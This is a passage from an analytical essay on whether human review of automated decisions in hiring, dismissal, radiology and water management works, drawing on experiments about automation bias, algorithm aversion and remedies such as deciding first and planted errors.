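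The other premise is that policymakers treat human oversight as the safeguard that makes a risky system acceptable. Green concludes that if the safeguard doesn't work, it gives officials a false sense of security, and they adopt systems they should have fixed or rejected. It also moves the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

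Some objections to automated systems would remain even if human reviewers caught every error. For example, some critics oppose police facial recognition because it expands surveillance. A reviewer who removed every false match would not address that objection and would make the system harder to oppose.

Green wants governments to justify automated systems before adopting them, not to remove the human and let the software run. An agency would write the justification, and the public would review and approve it. The agency would first ask whether the use is one that no government should allow, then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. It could mostly automate a decision that needs little discretion if the software is trustworthy, but people should decide without the software if it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion.

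In the cases between these extremes, the agency would have to test how people and the software perform together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners. It could adopt the system only if the results suggested that the system improved human decisions and that people could oversee it. Afterwards the agency would keep monitoring how staff used it. Canada's federal directive gives a department credit for letting staff override a system, but Green would also want evidence that they override it in the right cases.

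### Replies to Green

A defender of oversight laws could accept the first premise and still question the second, that such laws encourage adoption. Many agencies and employers would buy the software even without an oversight law, and for the people it affects, a poor reviewer may be better than none. Experiments on reviewers cannot settle the second premise, because it is about politics. Green's tests would also cost money, and a small agency might abandon useful software rather than pay for them.

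*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the field for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, which leaves research disconnected from the work overseers actually do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and no such bias in four. In five of the nine, online workers did tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent where experts did something close to their real job.

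This is a fair criticism of the broadest version of Green's first premise. A person paid a small fee to judge strangers has little reason to check anything, while a supervisor may have to face the employee he dismisses. But researchers have also tested professionals, and the results are not very reassuring.

### Two hiring experiments

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment for which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much borrowed money to repay. Professionals earned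 more if an applicant they chose had done well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from "fair" software that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from "generic" software that strongly favored men and slightly favored Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, since the professionals followed the generic software as much as the fair software. Professionals who decided without software somewhat favored women. Those who used the fair software did not, and those who used the generic software discriminated against women.

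Yet even when the software graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a system's advice, rather than automation bias. So reviewers can reject much of what software recommends and still adopt its bias.

The payment complicates the result, because the generic models were right about 92% of the time in the researchers' own checks and the fair ones about 85%. A professional who wanted the bonus therefore had some reason to follow the generic, discriminatory models despite noticing their bias. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which worked on the study, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent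 discrimination. That seems right for reviewers whose employer rewards something other than fairness.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people in the United States four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two white and two Black, Hispanic or Asian, depending on the group. The fifth was unqualified, so participants who chose only qualified candidates had to pick more from one racial group than the other. The researchers measured how often participants chose more white candidates than others.

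For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, participants without AI recommendations favored the white candidates 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI was less biased, participants' choices closely matched its recommendations, with no statistically significant difference. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes shifted their choices substantially toward them.

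The participants were recruited online and were not professional recruiters, though previous hiring experience made no significant difference. Another limitation is that the qualified candidates were equally good, so no single choice was a mistake. It is reasonable to break a tie by following a recommendation, but someone who breaks 100 ties by following biased recommendations will discriminate. Even a careful reviewer cannot detect this by looking at one file at a time, so someone has to check the totals, as the Platform Work Directive requires.

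### Too much trust or too little

A 2023 experiment on mammograms by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues provides evidence of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists first saw ten correct AI suggestions, which built up their trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The review cautions that the AI was simulated, so the figures do not transfer directly to a hospital.

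In other experiments, people distrusted advice more than they deferred to it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. These figures seem to be shares of all trials, including those with correct advice, so they understate how often people followed the advice when it was wrong. The experiment did not test whether people notice a problem that the software does not mention.

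Reviewers can come to reject fewer of a system's findings as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

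The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists had learned when the software was reliable, or that they were looking less carefully. The unchanged mortality favors the first explanation, but only weakly, because most errors would not be fatal. Goldsmith-Pinkham also examined cases where radiologists diagnosed an embolism that the software had not found. In 54% of the follow-up scans, the radiologist and the software agreed within 30 days that there was no embolism. Some of the embolisms may have cleared with treatment, but some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong.

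Reviewers who actively check a system's work can also miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They also sometimes misread the evidence they had.

### How review can add errors

A reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation or overturn a right one. Most oversight laws are written to prevent only the first mistake.

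Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 30 of the wrong ones but also overturns 45 of the 900 that were right.

| | Software alone | Software and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that take effect | 100 | 70 |
| Right recommendations that the reviewer overturns | 0 | 45 |
| Total errors | 100 | 115 |

The reviewer overrode the software 75 times, and 45 of those overrides were mistakes. She overturned only 5% of the correct recommendations, but there were nine times as many correct ones as wrong ones, so she added 45 errors while removing 30. A regulator who looked only at how often she disagreed with the software would not call her work rubber-stamping.

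Her review reduces the total number of errors only if the software's error rate is higher than *f* / (*c* + *f*), where *c* is the share of wrong recommendations she corrects (here 30%) and *f* is the share of right ones she overturns (5%). That threshold is 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14%. If the software were wrong in 200 cases out of 1,000, she would correct 60 and wrongly overturn 40, and errors would fall to 180. If it were wrong in only ten, then with the same rates she would correct three and wrongly overturn about 50, and errors would rise to about 57.

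But a count gives every error the same weight. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are to dismiss somebody. The reviewer saves 30 people from a wrongful dismissal but wrongly reprieves 45 whom the company had good reason to dismiss. Her review does more good than harm if a wrongful dismissal is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful reprieve (45 ÷ 30). If, to use invented figures, each wrongful dismissal does $20,000 of harm and each wrongful reprieve $5,000, she prevents $600,000 of harm and causes $225,000. If each review takes 20 minutes at $60 an hour, the reviews cost $20,000, which hardly changes the result.

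A legislature that thinks wrongly dismissing an employee is much worse than wrongly keeping one can therefore defend a duty to review even if total errors rise. SB 947 fits this reasoning quite well, because it requires a person to check decisions to dismiss employees but not decisions to keep them.

The same figures would be alarming at the water agency. If the 1,000 recommendations are to close a valve because the water may be contaminated, the operator avoids 30 needless closures but leaves 45 contaminated pipes open. It would make more sense to let the software close the valve and have a person decide when to reopen it.

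Reviewers can catch errors only if somebody can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the correct outcome is not fixed for some oversight tasks, for instance when the provider's statistical measure of fairness differs from what discrimination law requires.

### When the software is better than the reviewer

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It mattered a great deal which one that was. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination beat the better party by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. (A standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average, and half of one is a medium-sized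 effect.)

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers an almost entirely different set of 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also cover many ways of working with AI, not only approving its recommendations, so they are indirect evidence about oversight.

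*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a study done with oversight in mind, compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on the same questions. The questions tested knowledge, fact-checking, understanding of long texts and the ability to spot deception. The AI got 68.9% of them right, while the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions.

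These figures imply that the AI was right and the people wrong on roughly 28% of the questions. If the people had overruled the AI whenever they disagreed, they would have fixed about nine answers in every 100 and spoiled about 28. The researchers tried passing a question to people only when the AI's confidence was low compared with a set threshold or with the people's own confidence. This raised accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points, largely because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

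People also saw the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Almost all of the reliable gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. The improvement was not statistically significant where the AI was wrong.

The participants were not experts, and specialists would have done better on some questions. But GPT-5-mini is far behind the best current models, so the gap between the software and an ordinary reviewer has probably widened since then in many office tasks.

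Of the four purposes of human review, catching errors has lost the most support. A supervisor who checks the same scanner logs as software that is more accurate than he is will make few corrections and may introduce mistakes. He can still help if he finds information that was unavailable to the software, such as a worker's week of training.

The other purposes of human review depend less on catching errors. A person who is worse than the software at reading logs can still give an employee a fair hearing, and better prediction does not remove the need for discretion. Somebody must still answer for the dismissal, but Green warned about blaming supervisors for missing errors that most people would miss.

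### Remedies that researchers have tested

Making reviewers commit to their own view before they see the software's recommendation is one of the best-supported ways to reduce automation bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which this and similar measures reduced that bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. It also reports that three such measures did not reduce bias among 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among those who disliked effortful thinking. People also tend to find the most effective versions frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), so a busy supervisor may type a token answer to get past the screen.

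*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomized trial with 70 American doctors. Doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, and those who wrote down their own view first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The trial did not include deliberately wrong advice, so it does not settle whether deciding first helps doctors catch errors. When doctors entered their own answers first, the AI's analysis seemed to draw on them, despite instructions to analyze the case independently. An employer that wants two separate opinions should therefore have the reviewer and the AI each work without seeing the other's answer.

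Explanations of the AI's advice have a weaker record. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians in the 2023 study that Assemblymember Bonta cited for AB 1979 were still misled by a biased model when they saw visual explanations of its advice. Across five studies with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* also summarizes, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but this was an exploratory comparison between experiments, and the gain may come from people accepting good advice more readily.

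The condition about effort suggests that explanations would work better if they took the reviewer straight to the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested something similar in debt cases where the defendant never responded and a court may rule by default. An AI assistant pointed reviewers to the relevant passages in the creditor's documents. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and review took 24% to 34% less time. These reviewers were checking a creditor's paperwork, not an AI's decision, but the warehouse task is much the same. A note such as "Two shifts contain no scans", with a link to the logs, would probably help a supervisor more than a chart of the factors behind the score.

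Giving each reviewer fewer cases is the most obvious remedy, but little direct evidence supports it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) calls the research inconclusive on whether mental workload and time pressure increase automation bias. Twenty seconds per file is clearly too short, but it is much less certain that a supervisor with 40 minutes would catch more errors than one with 20 minutes. Extra time may not help a supervisor who has come to believe, from using the software, that checking is pointless. In an earlier study cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters with high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

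Making each correction easier may matter more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions while labeling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. This supports the earlier objection to long override forms, and the problem is easy to fix.

An older study also supports holding reviewers accountable for results. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. But reviewers have to be accountable for the result that oversight is meant to protect. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned more for picking productive applicants, and nothing for treating men and women equally. A supervisor whose bonus depends on the warehouse's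 output has a similar incentive to accept a harsh score.

Planting errors in a system's output is mainly a way to measure how often reviewers catch them. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. The study does not establish that planting errors makes reviewers more alert.

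The test should include correct recommendations too. If the warehouse company gave its supervisors 100 old files in which the software's recommendation was known to be wrong and 100 in which it was right, it could estimate the share of errors they correct and the share of sound decisions they wrongly change. Before dismissing anyone, it could use these figures and an estimate of the software's error rate to work out whether the supervisors' review reduces errors. This is a small version of the test that Green wants governments to run, and it would take two supervisors about a week at 20 minutes a file.
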